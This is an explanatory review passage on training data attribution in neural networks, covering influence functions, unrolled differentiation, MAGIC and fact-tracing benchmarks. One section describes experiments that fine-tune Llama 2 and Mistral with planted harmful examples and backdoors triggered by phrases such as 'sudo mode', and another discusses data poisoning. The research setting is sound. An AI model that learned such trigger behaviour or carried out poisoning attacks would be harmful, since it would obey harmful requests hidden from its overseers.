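Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, studied how a prediction changes as training continues and proved that the formula does not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, slightly reweighting an example creates a new zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives its approximate position. But training is not guaranteed to reach that point.

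Suppose that two training runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, but that one gives an example an extra weight of ε. Schioppa and colleagues showed that after T steps the distance between their weights is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of the learning rates over the T steps, C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how steeply the loss and its gradient can change. Influence functions assume that the distance stays small and proportional to ε. The bound allows it to grow exponentially: the factor in brackets is about 8 when AS is 1 and about 22,000 when AS is 5. A bound of this kind does not prove that the runs really separate, so the researchers measured the distance for BERT, a language model, and for a ResNet image classifier. In both, it grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

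One experiment tested the predictions by reducing the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracking the loss on 16 test examples at every step. It compared the changes in loss with scores from the influence formula and from TracIn, whose simplest form is the dot product of the training and test examples' loss gradients. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, peaking at about 0.3 for TracIn, and it faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for T5 (another language model) and a vision transformer. The runs used identical batches and random settings, so different random choices cannot explain the fading.

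These results also depended on the solver. With conjugate gradients, the influence formula had no predictive power at any step, because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues (the smallest in the ResNet was about −5). Schioppa and colleagues switched to the conjugate residual method, which does not need a positive definite Hessian, and warned that a bad solver can make influence functions look useless.

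In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) considered people who have a finished model but cannot rerun its training, such as users of a downloaded model. They proposed measuring the model's sensitivity to an example by training it further with and without that example, subtracting one result from the other, and averaging over random seeds. This differs from measuring how much the example contributed during the original training.

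Their derivation also corrects the influence formula for early stopping. It adds to the example's gradient the amount that gradient would change if training continued on all the data. In the example with 100 numbers, the removed value, 10, has a gradient of −8.5 at θ = 1.5, and further training would raise it by 2.5. The corrected prediction is (−8.5 + 2.5)/100 = −0.06, close to the −0.061 that retraining gives. Researchers usually leave this correction out.

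Wei and colleagues compared eight methods on tables, images and text. Methods that use only gradients sometimes predicted the effect of further training well at first, but got worse as the training went on. Influence functions were more stable, but never did as well as the gradient methods at their best. This is evidence against the view that influence functions fail only because researchers compare them with the wrong experiment, since further training from the final weights is much closer to what they approximate, and simpler methods can still predict its effect better.

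### Uses that need true removal

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to "a different question than is normally assumed". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation, while *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that there is still no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions. Whether the PBRF is an adequate substitute for retraining depends on how the score will be used.

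Approximating the PBRF is adequate when the result can be checked without retraining. Finding wrong labels is the clearest case. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a digit dataset and ranked all the images by self-influence. Checking the top 20 per cent found more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. A person can see whether an image's label is wrong, so the score does not need to predict the loss of a retrained model correctly. The PBRF is also a suitable reference for comparing solvers, since a better solver should come closer to it.

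Influence scores can also help correct a particular mistake without retraining from scratch, provided their predictions hold for a few training steps. Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer for the query, and trained the model on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this fixed far more mistakes than relabelling random examples with the same original label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only about 2 per cent on average. This difference fits the earlier results, in which scores predicted short-term changes much better for BERT than for the ResNet.

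Other uses depend on what a model would have been like without the example. They include deciding which data to leave out of the next training run, and claiming that a model would not have produced a certain answer without a particular document. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned the example and raises the model's loss on that example. As a reader commented on the forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, learning something and then unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it. The example may have shaped features that the model now uses for many other inputs, and the first term of the PBRF penalises changes to the model's predictions on those inputs. The post recommends using influence functions to form hypotheses about how changing the data would affect behaviour, but finds no strong evidence that they predict such effects reliably.

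Data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training examples to make a model fail, belongs with these uses because an attack succeeds only if the model fails after training on the altered data. Bae and colleagues, however, list it among the uses for which the PBRF is enough. Koh and Liang showed that imperceptibly changing one training image could flip a classifier's prediction on 335 of 591 test images, but they retrained only the network's top layer. This made the problem equivalent to logistic regression, where influence functions and retraining agree. Their result therefore does not show that the PBRF could guide an attack on a network when all its layers are trained on the altered data.

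## Random seeds, training order and groups of examples

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, so retraining without a given example could produce any of a distribution of models.

The variation between training runs can be far larger than the effect of one example. Suppose that removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a researcher trains one model with the example and one without, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. That is 28 times the effect, so the difference has the right sign only about 51 per cent of the time. With N runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.02 × √(2/N). Reducing it to 0.0005, half the effect, requires 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without.

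Removing more data at once, as the linear datamodeling score (LDS) does, makes the effect easier to detect. If 100 examples each have this effect and the effects add up, removing them all raises the loss by 0.1, and a single run of each kind gives a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. Giving both runs the same starting weights and data order can also help, because much of the random variation cancels. If the paired losses had a correlation of 0.99, 32 pairs would be enough. But a single pair measures the effect for only one seed, which may differ from the average.

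### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the whole distribution as the quantity to predict. They define the distributional influence of an example z as

Δ(outcomes after training on all the data, outcomes after training without z)

where the outcomes are the values of some measurement, such as the query's loss, over many training runs. Δ can be any measure of how two distributions differ. It might be the difference between their means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

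These measures can rank examples differently. Suppose the query's loss is 0.5 in every run on the full data, but without z it is 0.3 in half the runs and 0.7 in the other half. The mean is unchanged, so the usual measure gives z no influence, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.04 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem, where removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much less certain. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance between runs, and the variance fell when they retrained without those examples. They also propose versions of the LDS for other measures, because the LDS compares only average outcomes and would miss such effects.

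They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and that a low correlation between influence scores and retraining may only mean that the researcher trained too few models. The calculation with 3,200 runs supports this for tests that use different seeds. But random variation between runs cannot explain the results of Schioppa and colleagues, whose paired runs shared every random choice and still drifted away from the predictions.

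### Influence functions without a convex loss

The distributional view also gives a new derivation of the influence formula. It follows an example's effect through training. Multiply the gradient of z by 1 − ε whenever z appears in a batch, so that ε = 0 is ordinary training and ε = 1 removes z. Let r be the rate at which the current weights change with ε. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives a rule for updating r:

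r ← (I − ηH) r + (η/B) ∇L(z, θ)

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch, and H is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The last term, which applies only when z is in the batch, adds the direct effect of leaving z out of this step. The first term carries forward the effect of leaving it out of earlier steps. Since Hr is a Hessian-vector product, it can be computed without forming the full matrix. Differentiating through the training run like this is called unrolled differentiation.

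On average, z appears in a fraction B/n of the batches and contributes (η/n)∇L(z) per step. If the weights settle at a minimum, r stops changing on average when Hr = (1/n)∇L(z). This gives r = (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z), the classical prediction for removing z.

The two calculations converge for the dataset of 100 numbers, which has 25 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses all the data at every step. The last three columns of the table give the change in θ from removing one of the 10s. The actual change comes from repeating the same number of steps without that 10.

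| Steps | θ with all the data | Unrolled prediction | Influence formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.0500 | −0.0800 | −0.0500 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.0650 | −0.0700 | −0.0653 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −0.0675 | −0.0650 | −0.0680 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −0.0663 | −0.0625 | −0.0668 |
| Convergence | 4 | −0.0600 | −0.0600 | −0.0606 |

Unrolling stays within about 1 per cent of the actual change throughout training. The influence formula's estimate is 60 per cent too large after one step and becomes accurate only as training converges.

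Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two also converge for losses that are not convex, under these conditions:

- The gradient of z and the Hessian are bounded and do not change abruptly as the weights move.
- The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough for training to travel any distance it needs to.
- The weights and r stay bounded, and the weights reach a local minimum, not a saddle point.
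- The gradient of z has no component along the flat directions at that minimum.
- The curvature in every other direction stays above some fixed positive value.
- Near the minima, training follows paths that converge quickly enough.

Unlike the classical derivation, the result allows for many minima. Under these conditions, r approaches the influence formula with the inverse taken only over the curved directions, plus a component along the flat directions. That component depends on the history of the run, and influence functions cannot capture it.

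Deep networks often fail the theorem's conditions on convergence and curvature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a small dataset of concrete strength. The correlation between the unrolled and influence-function predictions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The query's gradient lay almost entirely in the curved directions, so the missing component hardly mattered in this test.

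A second proof in the same paper replaces training with a probability distribution that favours model weights with a low loss, much like the one behind the local Bayesian influence function. When this distribution concentrates on the global minima, moving each sampled model by the influence formula gives the best approximation to the distribution without z, for small changes in the weight given to z. The proof assumes that the loss on z is the same at every global minimum.

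### Approximate and exact unrolling

The update rule for r follows one training example at a time. Reverse-mode differentiation gives the effects of all training examples on one query in a single backward pass, but it needs the weights from every training step. Storing them all is impractical for a large model. Some earlier work unrolled only the last pass through the data.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, which needs only a few saved copies of the weights, six in its experiments. SOURCE divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature are statistically stable within each one. If H and the gradient of z were constant over K steps, the update rule would sum to approximately

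(1/n) (I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a direction with curvature σ, this multiplies the gradient by (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. With ηK = 10, a curvature of 1 gives a multiplier of almost exactly 1, as in the influence formula. A curvature of 0.001 gives 9.95, where the influence formula gives 1,000, because the training is far too short to move the weights that far in such a flat direction. The length of training therefore limits the multiplier in flat directions, as damping does in the standard formula, but nobody has to choose λ.

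SOURCE estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. If a model was trained in several stages, SOURCE can treat each stage as its own segment. The paper reports that SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than existing methods, with the largest advantage for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages. The comparison averaged results from retrained models over random seeds, so it tested predictions about the training procedure rather than about one finished model.

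Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask about one particular model instead. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the query's loss becomes a definite function f(w) of the weights w given to the training examples. The predicted change from removing a set of examples is the sum of −∂f/∂wᵢ over the set. As with the influence score, a positive term means that the example lowers the query's loss. Researchers call this derivative a metagradient, because it passes through the whole training run. MAGIC computes it exactly, apart from rounding:

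1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final weights.
2. Go back one training step and load the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the batch from that point.
3. Record how much the weight of each example in the batch affected the query through that step.
4. Pass the gradient back through the step, and repeat from 2 until the start of training.
5. Add up the recorded effects for each example.

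The algorithm keeps only a few saved states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 photographs took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. However, MAGIC's computing time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows.

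Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with the same seed and order. With 1 per cent removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, where existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the share removed grew to 20 per cent, because a linear prediction gets worse as the training data differs more from the original.

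Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from the choice of target, since TRAK and EK-FAC have no access to the details of the run and so cannot predict variation specific to one seed. Still, the results show that the derivative with respect to an example's weight can predict the effect of actually removing examples from a deep network's training data. The poor results of ordinary influence functions must therefore come largely from how they approximate that derivative.

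The derivative is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to use the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the influence of the data in those steps.

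In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, a follow-up that Ilyas co-wrote, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to cover many queries with less computation and tested MAGIC again. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's average LDS over ten seeds was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

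Their method runs each backward pass on a weighted sum of many query losses, which gives the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. It pairs each pass with a Jacobian-vector product through the training run, then estimates every query's scores from the results. With 100 backward passes for 500 queries and 1 per cent of the data removed, their best method for predicting retraining had an LDS of 0.45 on the photographs and 0.55 on the stories. Using one backward pass for every five queries, instead of one for each, roughly halved the accuracy.

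### Long runs and large steps

Two papers from 2026 examine when differentiating through training stops working. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a method that differentiates through training but assumes plain gradient descent. Most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues derived a version of the method for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. The table gives the rank correlations between these estimates and the true effect for models trained with AdamW.

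| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

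Accounting for the optimiser used in training improved the predictions in every setting, but a high learning rate still ruined them for the convolutional network. Treating each update as linear adds a small error at every step, and larger steps add larger errors. These errors accumulate, so predictions were also worse for examples that appeared early in training. MAGIC, which Deng and colleagues did not test, removes the optimiser mismatch by differentiating the optimiser actually used, but its predictions are still linear.

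In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single arithmetic facts, descriptions in words, and lines of code. The queries were problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order the training data never contained.

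MAGIC failed on the 86-million-parameter model over the full run of 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each backward step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and almost 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained models per seed, neither figure was distinguishable from chance.

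Attribution was much more accurate over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues attributed the effects of 100 steps at a time, starting from four points before, during and after the model learned the skill. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. The plain dot product of gradients scored close to zero. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the window to 400 steps, but they also used smaller batches there, so the length may not be the only cause.

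MAGIC's near-perfect scores are compatible with its failure here, because even an exact derivative can be useless for prediction if training is so sensitive that removing an example produces a very different model. Pretraining a large language model takes many steps, so good results on fine-tuning do not show that MAGIC would work for pretraining.

Even accurate scores applied only to the training run they came from. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds to predict average behaviour, but when runs agree this little, a stable ranking would require many seeds, each taking several times as much compute as training. A high LDS with a fixed seed is therefore not evidence that an example would matter in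 another training run.

### Adding up scores for a group

Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable than individual rankings. In every run, worked examples and single facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data. Their average scores were close to zero, so adding up the scores would have predicted almost no effect from removing either category. But when Lee and colleagues removed worked examples from eight passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. A sum of scores can therefore be very misleading, although in this case the scores covered much shorter stretches of training than the deletion did, and the worked examples were especially important because they shared the test's format.

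Many practical questions are about groups of training data. *Guda* (2026), a paper on attributing generated images to such groups, gives copyright assessment and payment to data providers as examples. Adding up the members' influence scores does not account for how the members affect one another.

For the 100 numbers, the influence formula is accurate when one 10 is removed. When all 25 are removed, it predicts a change in θ of −1.5, but the actual change is −2, as the mean falls from 4 to 2. The error is the same as for removing the 10 from the original four numbers, because the formula doesn't account for how removing examples changes the curvature. A Newton step with the Hessian of the remaining data gives the correct change, but requires a new matrix inversion for each group.

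In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a compromise that calculates each example's effect using the Hessian without that example, then adds up the results. For models such as logistic regression, this only requires dividing each predicted parameter change by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Cook used the same kind of correction for single points in linear regression.

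The correction matters most when there are at least about as many parameters as examples. Suppose each example has its own parameter, and each pair adds ½(θᵢ − zᵢ)² + ⅛θᵢ² to the total loss, where the second term penalises large weights. If zᵢ = 10, then θᵢ = 8, and removing the example sends θᵢ to 0. The example's gradient is −2 and the curvature is 1.25, so the influence formula predicts a change of −1.6. The leverage is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and dividing −1.6 by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 gives −8, the exact change. The rescaled predictions for a group also add up to the exact change from removing it, because each example affects a different parameter.

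Rescaling helps far less when the examples in a group resemble one another. It changes the prediction for the 25 copies of 10 from −1.5 to only −1.515, since each copy's leverage is 1/100. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between rescaled predictions and the Newton step. The bound grows with the square of the group's size and with the overlap between the examples' gradients and curvatures. Photographs by one artist or documents on one subject may overlap heavily.

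Their main experiments used logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, and removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled predictions were close to the measured values. The difference disappeared when examples far outnumbered parameters or when the penalty on large weights was strong. In another test, they added a mislabelled photograph to the training data, and the rescaled method predicted the effect of removing it much more accurately, which matters for detecting poisoned data. All these models were convex and used fixed features, so the results do not show that rescaling works when a deep network learns its own features.

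### Image generators with removable examples

Another way to avoid both approximation and repeated retraining is to build a model from which examples can be removed. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, did this with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages to generate an image. They trained a group of these models, called an ensemble, each on about half of the data, and averaged their predictions at every stage. To remove an example, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the image again from the same starting noise.

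Each example has a binary code that determines which members of the ensemble are trained on it. With four members, the code 1100 means that only the first two are trained on the example. Switching those two off removes its influence completely, but an example with the code 1010 still influences the third member. There are six four-digit codes with two 1s, so four members are enough to give each of six examples or artists its own code. Most of Dai and Gifford's ensembles had 22 members, which allows 705,432 different codes with eleven 1s.

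They measured how much any single removal could matter by the counterfactual radius, the distance between the original image and the most different image that any one removal produces. Their larger study, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 (Yavuz, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, 2026). It used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, according to MIT's announcement, *When AI art has no author* (2026). The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. For large training sets, removing any one image, or often every image by one artist, left the generated image essentially unchanged.

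Some of this decline is expected, because an influence score is divided by n to predict the effect of removal. But the decline persisted when the researchers held the removed fraction of the data constant. It also appeared in a small-scale check with 1,282 separately trained models, so switching off ensemble members does not explain it. An ensemble might still depend less on single examples than one large network does. The study also does not show whether the same decline occurs in language models.

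The 2024 paper also found that visual similarity is poor evidence of influence. Removing the training image most like the generated one tended to change the result a lot when the training set was small, but with large sets it often made no more difference than removing any other image. An attribution method that returns lookalikes can therefore seem convincing without identifying anything the output depended on.

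Dai argues in the announcement that if removing each item on its own leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This holds for single removals, but it does not show that the output is independent of the data. If a training set contains twenty copies of a photograph, removing one may change nothing even though the twenty together determine the result. Dai also told Yavuz that a generator trained without a well-known David Hockney painting might still produce something like it from parodies and other traces in the data. The 2024 paper did not test removing several sources at once.

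Because of the decline, even a perfectly accurate leave-one-out score may be close to zero for every example, and the top-ranked example may have made no noticeable difference. Checking rankings by retraining also gets harder. If an example's effect falls in proportion to 1/n while the variation between runs stays the same, ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many runs. The invented case at the start of this section would then need 320,000 runs of each kind instead of 3,200.

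## Language-model tests in which the source of a behaviour is known

Researchers can test attribution methods without measuring the small effects of single examples. They either plant examples that teach a model something new or identify all the existing examples that could have taught it a certain skill or fact. The attribution method then ranks the training data for a query about that behaviour, and the researchers count how many of the top-ranked examples are ones they planted or identified.

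For the count to be meaningful, it should be well above the group's share of the data, which is what a random ranking would achieve. The group should also be the real source of the behaviour. Researchers can check this by training a second model without that group, though some studies skip this step.

### Planted examples in fine-tuning data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did badly on most tasks of this kind. They used LoRA to fine-tune two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on three tasks:

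- **Harmful data:** They mixed 20 examples of a model obeying harmful requests with 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples. The query was a harmful answer, and the 20 harmful examples counted as its source.
- **Classes:** The training data contained sentences expressing five emotions, ten kinds of sentence transformation (such as reversing the word order), or ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Examples from the query's own class counted as its source.
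- **Backdoors:** The model learned to obey harmful requests only if they ended in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode". Examples with the same trigger as the query counted as its source.

The tests compared the dot product of gradients, LiSSA and DataInf with a baseline, representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on the query with those on each training example and uses no gradients. For Llama 2, the table shows how often the top-ranked example came from the right group. The chance figures for backdoors are calculated as if examples without a trigger formed one more group of equal size.

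| Task | Chance | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of examples | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 25% | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
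| Arithmetic | 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 50% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, three triggers | 25% | 32.7% | 37.0% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 17% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

Mistral's results were similar. With five triggers, the three gradient methods were right for 16 to 20 per cent of queries, which is about chance level.

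The evidence that the chosen group was the real source is strongest for the harmful-data task. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, Llama 2 obeyed 0.48 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. The evidence is weaker for the classes task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples each method ranked highest. On emotions and sentence transformations, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. On arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well.

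On the mixture with 8 per cent harmful data, the dot product and LiSSA did far worse than chance for Llama 2, so some harmless examples must have systematically outranked the harmful ones. Gradient size is a likely reason, because Li and colleagues did not rescale the gradients to equal length. TrackStar does so to stop long passages from dominating.

The choice of query may also have contributed. One query was a numbered list of instructions for insider trading, and DataInf's top result was a harmless list of ways to recycle paper. The loss on such an answer depends on every word, so training on one numbered list may really make another more likely. Li and colleagues were looking for the examples that made the model obey, and a query that compared the harmful answer with a refusal would have measured this more closely.

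### Do the proposed causes fit the evidence?

Li and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is approximation error. They argue that when the Hessian H has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in few directions, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, so the influence score reduces to the dot product of gradients. The near-identical results for LiSSA and the dot product seem to support this.

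The argument requires every curvature to be much smaller than λ, in addition to low rank. But under the damping rule that Li and colleagues took from Grosse and colleagues, the largest curvature is at least ten times λ. Li and colleagues illustrated the effect with simulated matrices instead of a model's Hessian.

A simpler explanation is that LiSSA ran for only ten steps, which may be too few to change its ranking much from the dot-product ranking it starts with. The tests also did not include EK-FAC. The results are therefore good evidence against these fast approximations, but weaker evidence against accurately computed influence scores.

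The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated, while representation similarity stayed accurate. Incomplete convergence violates the theory's assumptions, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same methods reached at least 94 per cent on arithmetic for both models. Arithmetic problems of the same kind were probably easy to match because they came from templates and shared most of their wording.

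The third is that changes in a model's parameters do not reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights equally far, by 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it obeyed changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 with the harmful data. The influence score avoids this problem because it depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. If the query's gradient is (1, 0), moving the weights by (0.13, 0) changes the loss by about 0.13, while moving them by (0, 0.13) has no first-order effect.

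### Fact tracing and keyword search

In fact tracing, the query is a fact and the source is any training text that states it. Akyurek and colleagues (2022) built an early benchmark for this in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. As *TRAK* (2023) describes the benchmark, a researcher fine-tunes a language model to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia abstracts, then checks whether an attribution method can find the abstracts that express a given fact.

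The baseline was BM25, a keyword search that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 does not use the model, yet it beat every attribution method, even after Akyurek and colleagues had optimised the methods' settings. The attribution methods were much more competitive on synthetic data, especially when the same fact appeared in different wordings. One obstacle was gradient saturation. Once a model has learned an example well, the example's gradient is small, so a text that taught the model a fact can look unimportant at the end of training.

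BM25's advantage depends partly on shared wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on another fact-tracing method, reports that paraphrasing the queries greatly reduced BM25's precision and recall on the benchmark. Gradient methods can also rely on surface features. The same paper reports that TracIn, a gradient method, tended to retrieve sentences in which the same word had been hidden as in the query.

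Chang and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter model to compare TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which searches by the similarity of text embeddings. They measured how often the top ten results included a passage that states the fact. They also trained the model for one extra step on each result separately and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Text searched | Method | Fact stated in top ten | Average rise in probability |
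|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| | Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| | Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |
| 365 million C4 passages | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| | Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact, but training on the passages it retrieved raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. Training on TrackStar's passages also had more effect than training on a sentence that states the fact.

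A text can therefore influence an answer without stating it. Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported a reasonable guess. For a query about a Dutch man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, which the model correctly gave as Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different person named Alemayehu. Other results look like errors, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac was formed. TrackStar found more passages that state the fact when models were larger and trained on more text.

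The extra-step test favours gradient methods, because the effect of one small step is close to a dot product of gradients. It also measures what a passage would add to the already trained model, which may have been trained on many sentences stating the fact. The test therefore doesn't show that passages stating a fact mattered less in the original training.

### Removing a grammatical phenomenon or fact before training

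In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) included the missing check of whether a model's correct answers depended on particular training sentences. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained a grammatical phenomenon or supported a set of facts. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

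The four grammatical phenomena were:

- quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars"
- reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "herself"
- questions with "which": "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- negative polarity items, which need a context such as a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"

Each query was a pair of this kind. The researchers subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, which reduces the effect of what the two versions share. They compressed all gradients, rescaled them to length 1, and searched a sample of about 5 million sentences.

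The next table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. "Lost" is the number of queries that only the full model got right, and "gained" is the number that only the filtered model got right. The last three columns give the average share of the top ten sentences that contained the phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Lost | Gained | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
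|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Questions with "which" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, a result counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France. At most 35 per cent of the top ten results were hits for the model trained on this corpus, and at most 26 per cent for another model trained on Wikipedia. Both figures are far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1 per cent of either corpus. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts.

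Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed for each training budget, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders. Some queries would therefore have changed from right to wrong by chance. The number gained, meaning those that changed from wrong to right, gives a rough idea of how many. Quantifiers and negative polarity items gained only one query each, so nearly all the queries lost in those categories probably depended on the removed sentences. But for facts, the model trained on the main corpus lost 52 queries and gained 30, and the Wikipedia model lost 261 and gained 158.

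Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. If most of the gains were random instead, more than half of the lost facts may not have depended on the removed sentences. The low scores for facts may then be partly due to the queries.

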